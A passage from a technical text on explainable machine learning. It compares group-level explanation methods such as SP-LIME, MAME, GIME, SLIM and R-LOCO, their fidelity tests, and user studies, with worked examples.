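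Explained variance is a more direct check than agreement because it compares the curves with the model's own predictions. But it measures only one kind of fidelity, and Shanklin and colleagues showed how easily different tests of fidelity conflict. It also describes the average fit across the data, so the 9.8% of variance that Effector's regional curves leave unexplained on the bicycle data may be concentrated in a few regions. An analyst who relies on one region should also compute explained variance within that region.

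## Building group explanations from LIME models, and testing them on people

The trees in the previous section search for segments where curves or SHAP values describe the model well. Group explanations can also be built from LIME, because each LIME explanation is a small model that makes its own predictions. An analyst can select a few of these models to read, merge similar ones, or fit one surrogate to a group of inputs.

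### SP-LIME picks examples

The LIME paper includes SP-LIME (submodular pick), a procedure for choosing which explanations to read. The user sets a budget, the number of explanations they are willing to inspect. SP-LIME explains every input and gives feature $j$ the score $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |\phi_{ij}|}$, the one that van der Linden and colleagues criticised for rewarding frequent words. It then looks for the set $V$ of inputs, within the budget, that has the greatest coverage:

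$$c(V) = \sum_j I_j \cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl[\phi_{ij} \neq 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\bigr]$$

The factor after $I_j$ is 1 if at least one chosen explanation uses feature $j$, and 0 otherwise. Finding the best set is intractable for large datasets, so SP-LIME adds one input at a time, always the one that raises coverage most. This greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible coverage, because adding an input to a set never raises coverage more than adding it to a subset of that set.

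Take four hours from a hypothetical bicycle-rental model, with these LIME coefficients:

| Input | Hour | Temperature | Humidity | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild morning | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Heatwave afternoon | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet evening | 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Windy night | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Score $I_j$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The mild morning and the heatwave afternoon each cover hour and temperature, for a total of 6. Suppose SP-LIME breaks the tie in favour of the morning. The wet evening then adds 2 for humidity, and the windy night would add 1. The heatwave would add nothing, because it covers the same features as the morning and coverage ignores the signs of the coefficients. With a budget of three, SP-LIME covers every feature but leaves out the heatwave, the only input where warmth reduces rentals.

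SP-LIME selects examples but doesn't summarise segments. It doesn't assign the remaining inputs to those examples, so a reader can't tell how many hours behave like the mild morning or where that explanation stops applying.

### MAME merges explanations into a tree

Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), fit all the LIME models together and gradually force them to agree. Their method, MAME, looks for coefficient lists $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, one per input, that minimise

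$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_{z \in N_i}\psi(x_i,z)\bigl(f(z) - z^{\top}\theta_i\bigr)^2 + \alpha_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_1\Bigr] + \beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert_2$$

Here $N_i$ is a set of perturbations of $x_i$, and $\psi$ gives more weight to those close to $x_i$. The squared error keeps each surrogate faithful to the model near its own input, and the penalty with weight $\alpha_i$ sets small coefficients to zero. The last term penalizes differences between pairs of explanations. The analyst chooses the weights $w_{ij}$ to specify which pairs of inputs should have similar explanations.

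When $\beta$ is zero, the problem separates into $n$ ordinary LIME fits. Raising $\beta$ makes the explanations more similar. Because the last term uses distances rather than squared distances, it can make two explanations exactly equal, and their inputs then form a group.

The four background days of the rental model with the product term show how this works. The true temperature slope is 2 on working days and 6 at weekends, and LIME might estimate it with some noise as 1.8, 2.2, 5.6 and 6.4. Suppose the analyst links each day to its neighbours in order of predicted rentals and drops the sparsity penalty, and that the fit term is the squared distance from LIME's own slope. The slopes that minimise the total are:

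| $\beta$ | 10-degree working day | 20-degree working day | 10-degree weekend day | 20-degree weekend day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The working days merge at 0.8, the weekend days at 1.6, and the two groups at 8. Recording these merges gives a tree with single-case explanations as its leaves, two segments in the middle, and a global explanation at the root. The root's slope of 4 matches the slope of the partial dependence curve.

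The pull also distorts the slopes. At $\beta = 4$ the segments are right, but their slopes are 3 and 5. MAME corrects this at the end by refitting a surrogate to each group without the pull, which here gives slopes of 2 and 6.

In their experiments, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also link inputs with neighbouring predictions, assuming that similar predictions have similar explanations. This assumption can fail, as in the rental model, which predicts 100 rentals for both a 30-degree working day and a 5-degree weekend day, although the slope is 2 for the first and 6 for the second. The researchers warn that these links strongly affect the lower levels of the tree and advise choosing them with care.

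### What the infidelity scores compare

To test the trees, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues used a measure called infidelity. It moves an input $x$ to a baseline $x_0$, where each numerical feature is zero and each categorical feature takes its rarest value, and compares the change that the explanation predicts with the actual change:

$$\bigl((x-x_0)^{\top}\theta(x) - (f(x)-f(x_0))\bigr)^2$$

A new input gets the explanation of the nearest training input. The test used a random forest and a neural network on each of five datasets. MAME's infidelity was on average 11% lower than SP-LIME's for the random forests and 34% lower for the neural networks.

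The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Most of the 11% comes from a single synthetic dataset, where infidelity fell from 0.29 to 0.12. For a random forest trained on home-equity loans, SP-LIME scored slightly better than MAME, at 0.05 against 0.06. For neural networks, the improvement ranged from none to a drop from 0.37 to 0.12 on airline customers' requests.

The LIME explanations in this comparison were also unusually noisy because Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues used 10 perturbations per input, whereas LIME's software uses 5,000 by default for tabular data. When MAME refits a group of 100 inputs, it can use all 1,000 of their perturbations. Some of its advantage over SP-LIME probably comes from averaging out noise that would be lower in a normal LIME run.

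Another baseline, Two Step, merges finished LIME explanations with the same kind of pull, but without querying the model again. MAME's infidelity was only 2% lower than Two Step's for random forests and 8% lower for neural networks. By this measure, most of the gain comes from grouping the explanations, and checking them against the model during merging adds little. An analyst who already has LIME explanations could cluster them and lose little average fidelity.

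The gap between the two methods may be larger near the root of the tree, which is the part a reader who wants only four segments would use. The scores average over all levels, including those near the leaves, where both methods return explanations close to the original LIME ones.

An expert from the oil industry saw such a difference in a case study of pump failures at 2,500 wells. The researchers supplied both methods with links based on four known groups of manufacturers, so neither had to discover the groups. MAME's four clusters matched them, while Two Step's mixed them.

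### GIME learns where each explanation applies

MAME's groups have no description, so a person can't easily tell which one a new input belongs to. Gao, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2021), address this by learning the explanations and their regions together. In their method, GIME, the user sets the number of groups $K$. Each group has a surrogate $\theta_k$ and a direction $\phi_k$ in the input space. An input $x$ belongs to group $k$ with probability

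$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\tau\,\phi_k^{\top}x/\lVert x\rVert\bigr)}{\sum_{m}\exp\bigl(\tau\,\phi_m^{\top}x/\lVert x\rVert\bigr)}$$

where a larger $\tau$ makes the borders sharper. GIME minimises LIME's squared error, weighted by these probabilities. It starts from k-means clusters and alternates between improving the regions and refitting the surrogates.

For a model that predicts cars' fuel consumption, this produced four groups: American cars with many cylinders, American cars with few, Japanese cars with small engines, and European cars with low values for acceleration. A limitation is that the formula uses only the direction of $x$, so doubling every value of an input never changes its group.

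Gao and colleagues measured how well the surrogates predicted the model's output near unseen inputs. Two of their baselines reverse the order of the work: one clusters the inputs and then fits an explanation to each cluster, and the other explains every input and then clusters the explanations. These are the errors for three tables (lower is better):

| Method | Cars | Wine | Crime in communities |
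|---|---|---|---|
| Selected LIME explanations | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.532 |
| MAME | 0.212 | 0.356 | 0.493 |
| Explain, then cluster | 0.368 | 0.346 | 0.515 |
| Cluster, then explain | 0.157 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| GIME | 0.127 | 0.236 | 0.240 |

Clustering the inputs first beat MAME on all three tabular datasets, probably because an explanation helps with an unseen input only if someone can tell that it applies. This is easier when a group occupies one part of the input space, and groups of similar explanations may be scattered across it. On text, explaining first did better for two of the three datasets.

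More groups did not always help. For newsgroup posts, GIME's fidelity rose until there were about 15 groups and then slowly declined.

### Equi-explanation maps draw boxes

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) describes regions by ranges, such as "age 44 to 63 and cholesterol 126 to 285". Its algorithm starts with one box containing the whole region of interest and computes an explanation at each corner. If the explanations differ by more than a chosen threshold, it cuts the box in half along the feature for which the explanations on opposite faces differ most, and repeats the process. Finally, it merges boxes with similar explanations.

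For the corner explanations, Chowdhury and colleagues replace LIME with a method they expect to vary less. It searches for the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes and fits a linear model there. On two medical datasets, a map with four regions matched the classifier's predictions on 86% and 88% of test points, compared with 49% and 56% for SP-LIME.

The test points were drawn uniformly from the region of interest, so many may not resemble real patients. The corners have the same problem, because each combines an extreme value of every feature. There are also $2^d$ corners for $d$ features, or 8,192 for 13 features.

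The maps are also long, with about five times as many figures to take in as SP-LIME's explanations. The researchers scored interpretability as one divided by the number of figures a reader receives, which gave the maps 0.017 and SP-LIME 0.083. The comparison is slightly unfair to the maps, since the extra figures are the boundaries that SP-LIME doesn't provide.

### Surrogates fitted to a partition

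*Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) keeps LIME's idea of a simple surrogate but fits it to the model's predictions for the training inputs instead of perturbed ones. The surrogate in this method, SLIM, is a tree with an additive model in each leaf. At every step, SLIM tries many splits, fits an additive model on each side, and keeps the split with the lowest total squared error. Because the leaf models can fit curved effects of single features, most of the remaining error comes from interactions. SLIM therefore tends to split where features interact, as FD-Trees and GADGET do.

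This is called supervised partitioning because the model's predictions guide the splits. Clustering the inputs instead can produce different partitions from different starting points, which *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (2018), the forerunner of SLIM, gives as a reason to prefer supervised partitioning.

SLIM needs no kernel width and never evaluates the model on impossible inputs. On the bicycle data it produced only three segments: days off, working days below about 16 degrees, and warmer working days. These explained 98.6% of the variance in an XGBoost model's predictions on test data. The leaf curves show that cold weather reduces rentals less in the morning rush than at other times of a working day.

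Using fewer leaves can raise the error substantially even when the explained variance falls only slightly. In a simulation with several interactions, cutting the tree from 32 leaves to 12 lowered the explained variance from 99.2% to 98.5% but raised the mean squared error from 0.071 to 0.123. SLIM's predictions also jump at the borders between leaves, as CALM's do.

In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tested 12 ways of turning a random forest into a readable model, using 67 real or benchmark datasets and 11 simulations. For regression, SLIM reproduced the forest's predictions best overall. But in a simulation where one feature decides which three others matter, a method based on short rules came closest to the forest. In simulations with linear effects, a plain linear model reproduced the predictions well but used a different mix of features from the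 forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that a surrogate should use the features that the forest uses, as well as match its predictions.

### LIME's rules describe one feature at a time

LIME can also describe existing clusters. The analyst trains a classifier to recognise members of a cluster, then uses LIME to explain the classifier. *Beyond Feature Importance* tests this on 120 artificial datasets, each with a known pattern in two to four of its 10 to 100 features. In the reported explanations, LIME's four highest-ranked rules contained no clearly irrelevant features.

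The rules did not show the patterns themselves. Each rule covers a range of one feature, so two features that rise and fall together appear as separate thresholds, with no sign that they are related. In one pattern, two features were high and two were low, but the top four rules included only three of these features because two rules were about the same one.

Averaging more LIME explanations can't recover a relationship that none of them can represent. The linear surrogates in MAME and GIME are similarly limited. Each feature has a single coefficient within a segment, so an interaction can appear only as a difference between segments.

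### What people did with the explanations

LIME's designers tested SP-LIME by asking people to choose between two text classifiers. The first had learned from raw newsgroup posts, and the second from posts with many misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Each condition had 100 participants, who saw six-word explanations of six posts. These few examples could be enough for people to identify the second classifier as better, and they did so more often when SP-LIME had picked the posts than when the posts were random.

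Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues set a harder task, in which participants had to predict the model's output. They asked 30 data scientists from three technology companies to act as loan officers. The model was a random forest that predicted whether applicants would repay a home-equity loan. Each participant saw four clusters and their explanations, produced by one of three methods, with ten people per method. For each of ten new applications, they chose the most similar cluster and guessed the model's predicted probability of repayment.

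| Method | Mean squared error of the guesses | Correct clusters out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MAME | 0.033 | 7.5 |
| SP-LIME | 0.110 | 2.9 |
| Two Step | 0.109 | 0.7 |

All of MAME's advantages were statistically significant. A squared error of 0.033 means a typical answer was off by about 18 percentage points, and 0.11 means it was off by about 33. If the model's probabilities had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, answering 50% every time would have given a squared error of 0.083. The explanations from SP-LIME and Two Step may therefore have been worse than no explanation, but the study had no group without explanations to check this.

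With four clusters, random guessing gives 2.5 correct answers out of 10. SP-LIME's readers did hardly better, which is unsurprising because SP-LIME isn't designed to produce clusters. Two Step's readers scored far below chance, so something about its clusters consistently misled them. They may have judged similarity by the features they saw, while the clusters reflected similar coefficients.

These large differences don't appear in the infidelity scores. On the same loan data, also with a random forest, MAME and Two Step both scored 0.06, and SP-LIME scored 0.05. In the infidelity test, a program found the right explanation for each input, but the participants had to find it themselves.

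### Small samples and different tasks

Ten people per method is enough to detect an effect as large as MAME's. The study's main weakness is that it used only one dataset and one set of four clusters per method. More participants would have made the averages more precise, but researchers would need to test more datasets to learn whether MAME usually produces clearer clusters.

Gao and colleagues' study gives a reason for caution. Five native English speakers matched five unseen inputs to explanations and predicted the model's output, which makes 25 answers for each method and dataset. The comparison included MAPLE, another method for explaining single predictions. On the car data, the numbers of correct answers were:

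| Method | Matched to the right explanation | Output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GIME | 24 | 23 |
| Cluster, then explain | 21 | 19 |
| MAPLE | 20 | 20 |
| MAME | 20 | 19 |

Here MAME did no better than clustering the inputs first. GIME led MAPLE by three correct predictions, which is encouraging, but the result comes from only five people. On film reviews, GIME led the next-best method by two predictions, 21 to 19.

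Which method performs better can also depend on the task. Chowdhury and colleagues asked ten students with some training in machine learning to use an equi-explanation map and a list of if-then rules produced by a method called MUSE. The students were 8.5% more accurate with the rules when predicting the classifier's answer, but 46% more accurate with the map when naming the main features for one part of the input space.

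Both results make sense given the formats. A rule gives the answer directly, while a map lists each feature's weight. The correct answers to the question about features also came from LIME, whose explanations use weights too. Seven of the ten students found the map more informative, but only three found it easier to understand.

Ratings like these can't replace a test of performance. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of a robot that talks with groups of people, participants preferred hierarchical explanations to flat ones, but neither kind helped them predict the robot's behaviour better than no explanation.

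Whether people need an explanation of more than a single prediction also depends on their task. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), global explanations helped in studies where people judged predictions from data, such as the risk that an offender would reoffend. They only added work where people could check a prediction by reading the text behind it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered what explanations the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires. They found global SHAP explanations uninformative and wanted some reference to the customer's own case. A segment-level explanation would be more specific, but someone contesting a refused loan would still need to know how it applies to them.

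### How many segments, and how long a description

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, count how much a reader has to remember. If each linear explanation has $n$ coefficients, the reader has to remember $n$ for one global explanation, $kn$ for $k$ segments, and $Nn$ for separate explanations of $N$ inputs. Four segments with five coefficients each make 20 numbers, plus the descriptions of the segments. Tree regions add to the reading in the same way.

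Bo and colleagues reduce this load by explaining most cases with one set of coefficients and listing only the changes for unusual cases. In their example, a bathroom adds $17,000 to the predicted price of a typical house, and a further $51,000 if the house is large. They criticise MAME because its explanations can change freely from one node of the tree to the next, so a reader has to learn each one afresh. They also find the boundaries in equi-explanation maps too complex.

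A complicated boundary matters because a reader who picks the wrong segment may do worse than one who has only a global explanation. In the rental model, suppose half the days are working days and a reader wants to know the temperature slope. The global slope of 4 is always wrong by 2, a squared error of 4. A reader who knows both segment slopes makes no error after choosing the right segment, but is wrong by 4 after choosing the wrong one. If the reader is right with probability $p$, the expected squared error is

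$$16(1-p)$$

This is below 4 only if $p$ is above 75%. That threshold is easy to reach here, because anyone can tell a weekend from a working day. Reaching it would be much harder with clusters like those in the loan study, where readers using MAME chose correctly 75% of the time and readers using SP-LIME 29%. The threshold depends on the model. Adding segments generally makes each explanation fit its own segment better, but it also makes the choice harder.

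The words in a description matter as well as its length. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) compares explanations that choose features only for how informative they are with explanations that also favour features people understand. Participants had an estimated 64.5% chance of preferring the more understandable version for telecoms data and 71.5% for medical data. This suggests splitting segments on "weekend" rather than a technical index, even if the index separates the data slightly better, though the study didn't test segment descriptions.

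## Testing segment and instance explanations against a known answer

Fidelity scores usually compare an explanation with a trained model, and nobody knows for certain which features a trained model uses. Amoukou and Brunel instead write the model themselves as a short formula, then check whether each method finds the features in it. They compare LIME and SHAP with R-LOCO, their own segment-level method.

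Their simplest model has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$X_5$ does nothing and $X_6$ is a switch. When $X_6 \le 0$, the features in use are $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Designing only the data, and not the model, wouldn't give a known answer, because a trained model may not use every relevant feature. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images designed so that objects in the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label, but the network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

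### Shapley values for unused features

Take an input with $x_6 \le 0$. Once $X_6$ is known, the expected output is the sum of whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known. Until then, either rule could apply with equal probability, so the expected output is half the sum of the known values among $x_1$ to $x_4$. A feature that joins the known ones therefore adds:

| Feature joining | $X_6$ still unknown | $X_6$ already known |
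|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $x_1/2$ | $x_1$ |
| $X_3$ | $x_3/2$ | 0 |

In a random order, $X_6$ comes first half of the time, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{x_1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1 = \tfrac{3}{4}x_1, \qquad \phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{x_3}{2} + 0 = \tfrac{1}{4}x_3$$

$X_2$ and $X_4$ follow the same pattern. When the switch joins, it adds half of each known value among $x_1$ and $x_2$ and removes half of each known value among $x_3$ and $x_4$. Each of these is known half of the time, which gives $\phi_6 = (x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)/4$. For one input:

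| Feature | Value | In use | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.2 | Yes | 0.150 |
| $X_2$ | 0.1 | Yes | 0.075 |
| $X_3$ | 0.8 | No | 0.200 |
| $X_4$ | 0.4 | No | 0.100 |
| $X_6$ | Below 0 | Switch | −0.225 |

The values sum to the model's output of 0.3, as they should when the average output is zero. But $X_3$, which the model doesn't use, gets a larger value than $X_1$. Neither sampling noise nor correlation causes this, because the values are exact and the features are independent.

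Pooling helps rank the features correctly. Over all inputs with $X_6 \le 0$, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.375 for $X_1$, which is used in this segment, and 0.125 for $X_3$, which is not. The unused features still get a third as much attribution as the used ones, but this falls to zero if the analyst also takes the background data from the segment.

### How R-LOCO works

R-LOCO is short for "regional leave out covariates", a covariate being an input feature. It starts from LOCO, a global method that measures how much accuracy a model loses when it has to do without a feature:

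1. Train one model on all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out. Amoukou and Brunel use XGBoost.
2. On data held back from training, compute how much each input's squared error rises when each feature is left out. Every input now has a list of losses, one per feature.
3. Cluster the inputs by these lists. The default algorithm, affinity propagation, chooses the number of clusters itself.
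4. Average the losses within each cluster. Every member gets these averages as its explanation.
5. Assign a new input to the cluster with the smallest total distance to it in the input space.

As written, the last step favours small clusters, because a total over fewer members is smaller. An average distance would avoid this.

For the model with the switch, when $X_6 \le 0$, leaving out $X_1$ increases the loss by $x_1^2$ because the best remaining guess for $x_1$ is zero, while leaving out $X_3$ doesn't change the loss. The average increase over the segment is 1/3 for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_6$, and zero for the other features.

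The ranking stays right as long as less than half of a cluster comes from the wrong side of the switch. If that share is $c$, $X_1$ gets $(1-c)/3$ and $X_3$ gets $c/3$.

Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely on one side of the boundary, R-LOCO's attributions for features that don't define the boundary don't depend on the unused rule. The proof doesn't cover the switch, because it defines the boundary. The switch's loss is $(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)^2/4$, which depends on the unused features.

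### The results

Amoukou and Brunel tested three models, with 50 runs on each. The second model has ten features and is $x_1 + x_2^2 + \sqrt{|x_3|}$ or the same formula with $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$, depending on $X_{10}$. The third model is the sum of two terms. The first term is $3\sqrt{3}\,x_1x_2$ or $\sqrt{3}\,x_4x_5$, depending on $X_3$, and the second is $3x_6x_7$ or $x_9x_{10}$, depending on $X_8$, which gives four segments.

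If a model uses $k$ features for an input, the score is the share of those features that the method ranks in its top $k$. Amoukou and Brunel left the switches out of the scoring.

| Method | Sums | Curves | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO with the true segments | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs instead | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
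| Global LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The control with the true segments shows that most of R-LOCO's errors come from the clusters. On the products, clustering the losses was hardly better than clustering the inputs (67% against 65%). Changing the number of clusters didn't fix this. K-means scored between 57% and 64% with two to 20 clusters.

One likely reason is that a product is often close to zero even when the model uses it. For two features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the product is smaller than 0.1 in size for a third of all inputs. Leaving out either feature then causes almost no loss, so the list of losses carries little information about the segment.

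On the sums, R-LOCO's clusters matched the switch well. A decision tree trained to predict them split first on $X_6$ at 0.00, while the tree for the clustered inputs split first on $X_5$, which has no effect. The losses also varied less within R-LOCO's clusters, with an average variance of 0.002 against 0.012. An analyst can compute this variance for any model, even one whose formula is unknown.

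### A switch that the losses can't reveal

Amoukou and Brunel also give an example where the method fails:

$$f(x) = x_2 \cdot \operatorname{sgn}(x_1)$$

The slope of $X_2$ is 1 when $x_1$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so there are two clear segments. But the best guess is zero if either $X_1$ or $X_2$ is left out. Both losses are then $x_2^2$ in both segments, so no clustering algorithm can use them to tell the segments apart.

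One proposal is to include the signed differences between the full model's prediction and the reduced models' predictions. Here, both differences equal $f(x)$, so including them doesn't solve the problem when $X_2$ can be positive or negative. The inputs $(-0.3,\ 0.5)$ and $(0.3,\ -0.5)$ lie on opposite sides of the switch, but both have losses of 0.25 and differences of −0.5. Clustering would separate high outputs from low ones. SHAP values have the same weakness, since each feature gets half the output. FD-Trees could find the boundary, because splitting at $x_1 = 0$ removes the interaction.

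### Is the comparison fair?

The SHAP scores are surprisingly low. If the features in use have SHAP values of $3x/4$ and the unused ones $x/4$, ranking them by size should find 43/54 of the features in use, or 80%. The reported figure for the sums is 41%, about the same as picking two of the five candidates at random. Amoukou and Brunel used an exact SHAP algorithm, so approximation error is unlikely to explain the gap. Something else in the experiment must differ from the formula, and the 41% needs checking before anyone relies on it. The derivation still shows that SHAP attributes part of the prediction to unused features, but it doesn't explain a score as low as 41%.

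LIME's 53% is easier to explain. With a very wide kernel, the coefficient of $X_1$ is half the difference between its average inside the input's bin and its average outside, because half of the perturbations use the other rule. The formula for $X_3$ is the same, so LIME can't separate used features from unused ones and should score 50%. At the default width, perturbations on the input's side of the switch get only about 51% of the weight, so the result is nearly the same.

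The comparison also mixes two differences between R-LOCO and SHAP: what they measure and whether they group the inputs. On the sums, leaving out an unused feature doesn't change the loss for any input, so ideal losses would identify the features in use without any clusters. Averaging SHAP values over the true segments would also rank the features correctly. Amoukou and Brunel tested neither approach on the formulas, so their table can't show how much of the gain comes from segments.

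Another objection is that R-LOCO measures a loss of predictive accuracy, while LIME and SHAP explain an output. The two coincide in the test because the formula supplies both the outcomes and the predictions, but they can differ in a trained model. If the model has learned to rely on a feature that is pure noise, changing that feature changes the predictions, so SHAP assigns it importance, but leaving it out doesn't make the predictions less accurate. And if two features are near copies, such as temperature in two units, leaving out either one barely reduces accuracy, so both look unimportant.

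R-LOCO's explanation also ignores the input's values. It gives $X_1$ a score of 1/3 whether $x_1$ is 0.01 or 1, and it doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the output. Ignoring the values helps R-LOCO in a test that only checks which features the formula contains. SHAP ranks an unused feature too high mainly when the used features are close to their averages, as in the worked example, and so contribute little. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes a related point about such tests, arguing that a model's gradients are the wrong reference answer for methods that divide up its output.

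Leaving the switches out of the scoring is reasonable if the goal is to recover the active rule. Amoukou and Brunel argue that including them could bias the analysis because they may also count as globally important. But in the worked example, the switch $X_6$ determines which rule applies and has the largest SHAP value, so a user who wants to know why the output is 0.3 may need to know about $X_6$ most of all.

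### When an unused feature is relevant

Whether credit for an unused feature is an error depends on what the prediction is compared with. In the worked example, the output would have been 1.2 if the switch had been set the other way. Someone who asks why this input scored 0.3 when others with the same $x_3$ and $x_4$ scored 1.2 needs an explanation that includes those features. Merrick and Taly defend this contrastive reading.

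It doesn't suit every use. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and official guidance requires those reasons to relate only to factors the lender scored. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the scores of a rejected applicant and an approved reference applicant.

Suppose a lender's model had a switch like $X_6$. If the applicant and the reference applicant $b$ were on opposite sides of it, the unused $X_3$ would get $(x_3 - b_3)/2$ and might appear among the reasons. $X_3$ would get zero if both were on the same side, because no mixture of their values would activate the other rule. Choosing the reference from the applicant's own segment therefore removes the unused features from the explanation without changing the Shapley calculation.

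The test models favour segmentation because all three change abruptly at a threshold on one or two features, so correct segments exist. A smooth model such as $f = x_1x_2$ has no correct segments. Amoukou and Brunel advise caution in extending their results beyond models made of linear pieces, and acknowledge that R-LOCO assumes roughly additive behaviour within each region.

### Masking tests on real data

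For trained models, Amoukou and Brunel used a masking test. For each input, they set the $k$ features each method ranked most important to zero and measured how much the model's error rose. A larger rise is better. They then repeated the test with the $k$ least important features, where a smaller rise is better.

The test used XGBoost models for a diabetes dataset and for California house prices. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO beat every other method. On house prices, R-LOCO did best for the top three features and for the least important ones, but FD-Trees did slightly better when the test masked more than three important features.

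Amoukou and Brunel also clustered SHAP values with the algorithm R-LOCO uses and averaged them within each cluster. On the diabetes data, this pooling did not improve fidelity over plain SHAP values. They conclude that SHAP values don't contain enough information to identify the segments. A simpler possible explanation is that averaging replaces each input's own ranking with one shared by the cluster, while the test scores each input separately.

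R-LOCO has an advantage in this test because it ranks features by how much error their absence causes, and the test scores them by how much error masking them causes. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that an explanation method's rank in such tests depends on how closely its mathematics resembles the test's. The results on the two datasets therefore show that R-LOCO is good at finding features whose loss hurts accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that it describes how the model computes its output.

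R-LOCO explains inputs very quickly once trained. With training included, it took longer than SHAP on both datasets, slightly less time than LIME on the California data and longer than LIME on the diabetes data:

| Data | R-LOCO, training | R-LOCO, explaining | SHAP, total | LIME, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 33.5 s | 0.03 s | 20.7 s | 34.7 s |
| Diabetes | 1.6 s | 0.01 s | 1.4 s | 0.8 s |

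### What replaces a masked feature

Masking needs a replacement value, and zero can be a poor one. If the table isn't standardised, a latitude of zero puts a California house on the equator. In the model with the switch, setting $X_6$ to zero always selects the rule $x_1 + x_2$, so masking the switch replaces the whole formula for half of the inputs and changes nothing for the rest.

Other tests replace a feature with its average value or with values from similar inputs, or retrain the model without the feature. Retraining avoids strange inputs, but it measures what a new model can learn from the remaining features instead of how the original model uses them.

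Unfamiliar inputs can make the scores unreliable, as they did for the insertion test on Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network. Two other tests were less affected when that network responded erratically to unfamiliar colours. The correlation with the correct ranking fell from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion, which removes pixels in order of attribution, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Sensitivity-N, which compares changes in the output with sums of attributions.

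### Why masking tests conflict

Even with an agreed replacement value, two masking tests can prefer opposite explanations. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score and $R$ for the features that an explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness deletes them and sufficiency keeps only them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

A good explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. It should also have low infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the changes in the model's output implied by the explanation and the actual changes.

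Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features and a score of 20. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here uses these single deletions, and the other tests use the top two features:

| Attributions | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
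| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each test. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but keeping only its top two features gives a score of just 1. Feature 1 matters mostly in combination with features 3 and 4.

The model with the switch can produce the same kind of conflict. Take the worked example again, with an output of 0.3, count a higher output as support, and average over the background for every masked feature:

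| Features ranked highest | Only they are kept | Only they are deleted |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.15 | 0 |
| $X_3$ and $X_4$ | 0.60 | 0.30 |

$X_1$ and $X_2$ score better on comprehensiveness, because deleting them removes the whole output. The unused $X_3$ and $X_4$ score better on sufficiency, because keeping only them leaves a higher output than keeping only $X_1$ and $X_2$. This happens because the sufficiency test also masks the switch, which activates the unused rule.

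If the background contains only inputs with $X_6 \le 0$, keeping $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives 0.30 and keeping $X_3$ and $X_4$ gives 0. Both tests now rank the features in use above the others.

Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, divide the features into groups, such as patches of pixels, and prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreements among explanation methods and among fidelity tests. Without such interactions, a single explanation is best on every test.

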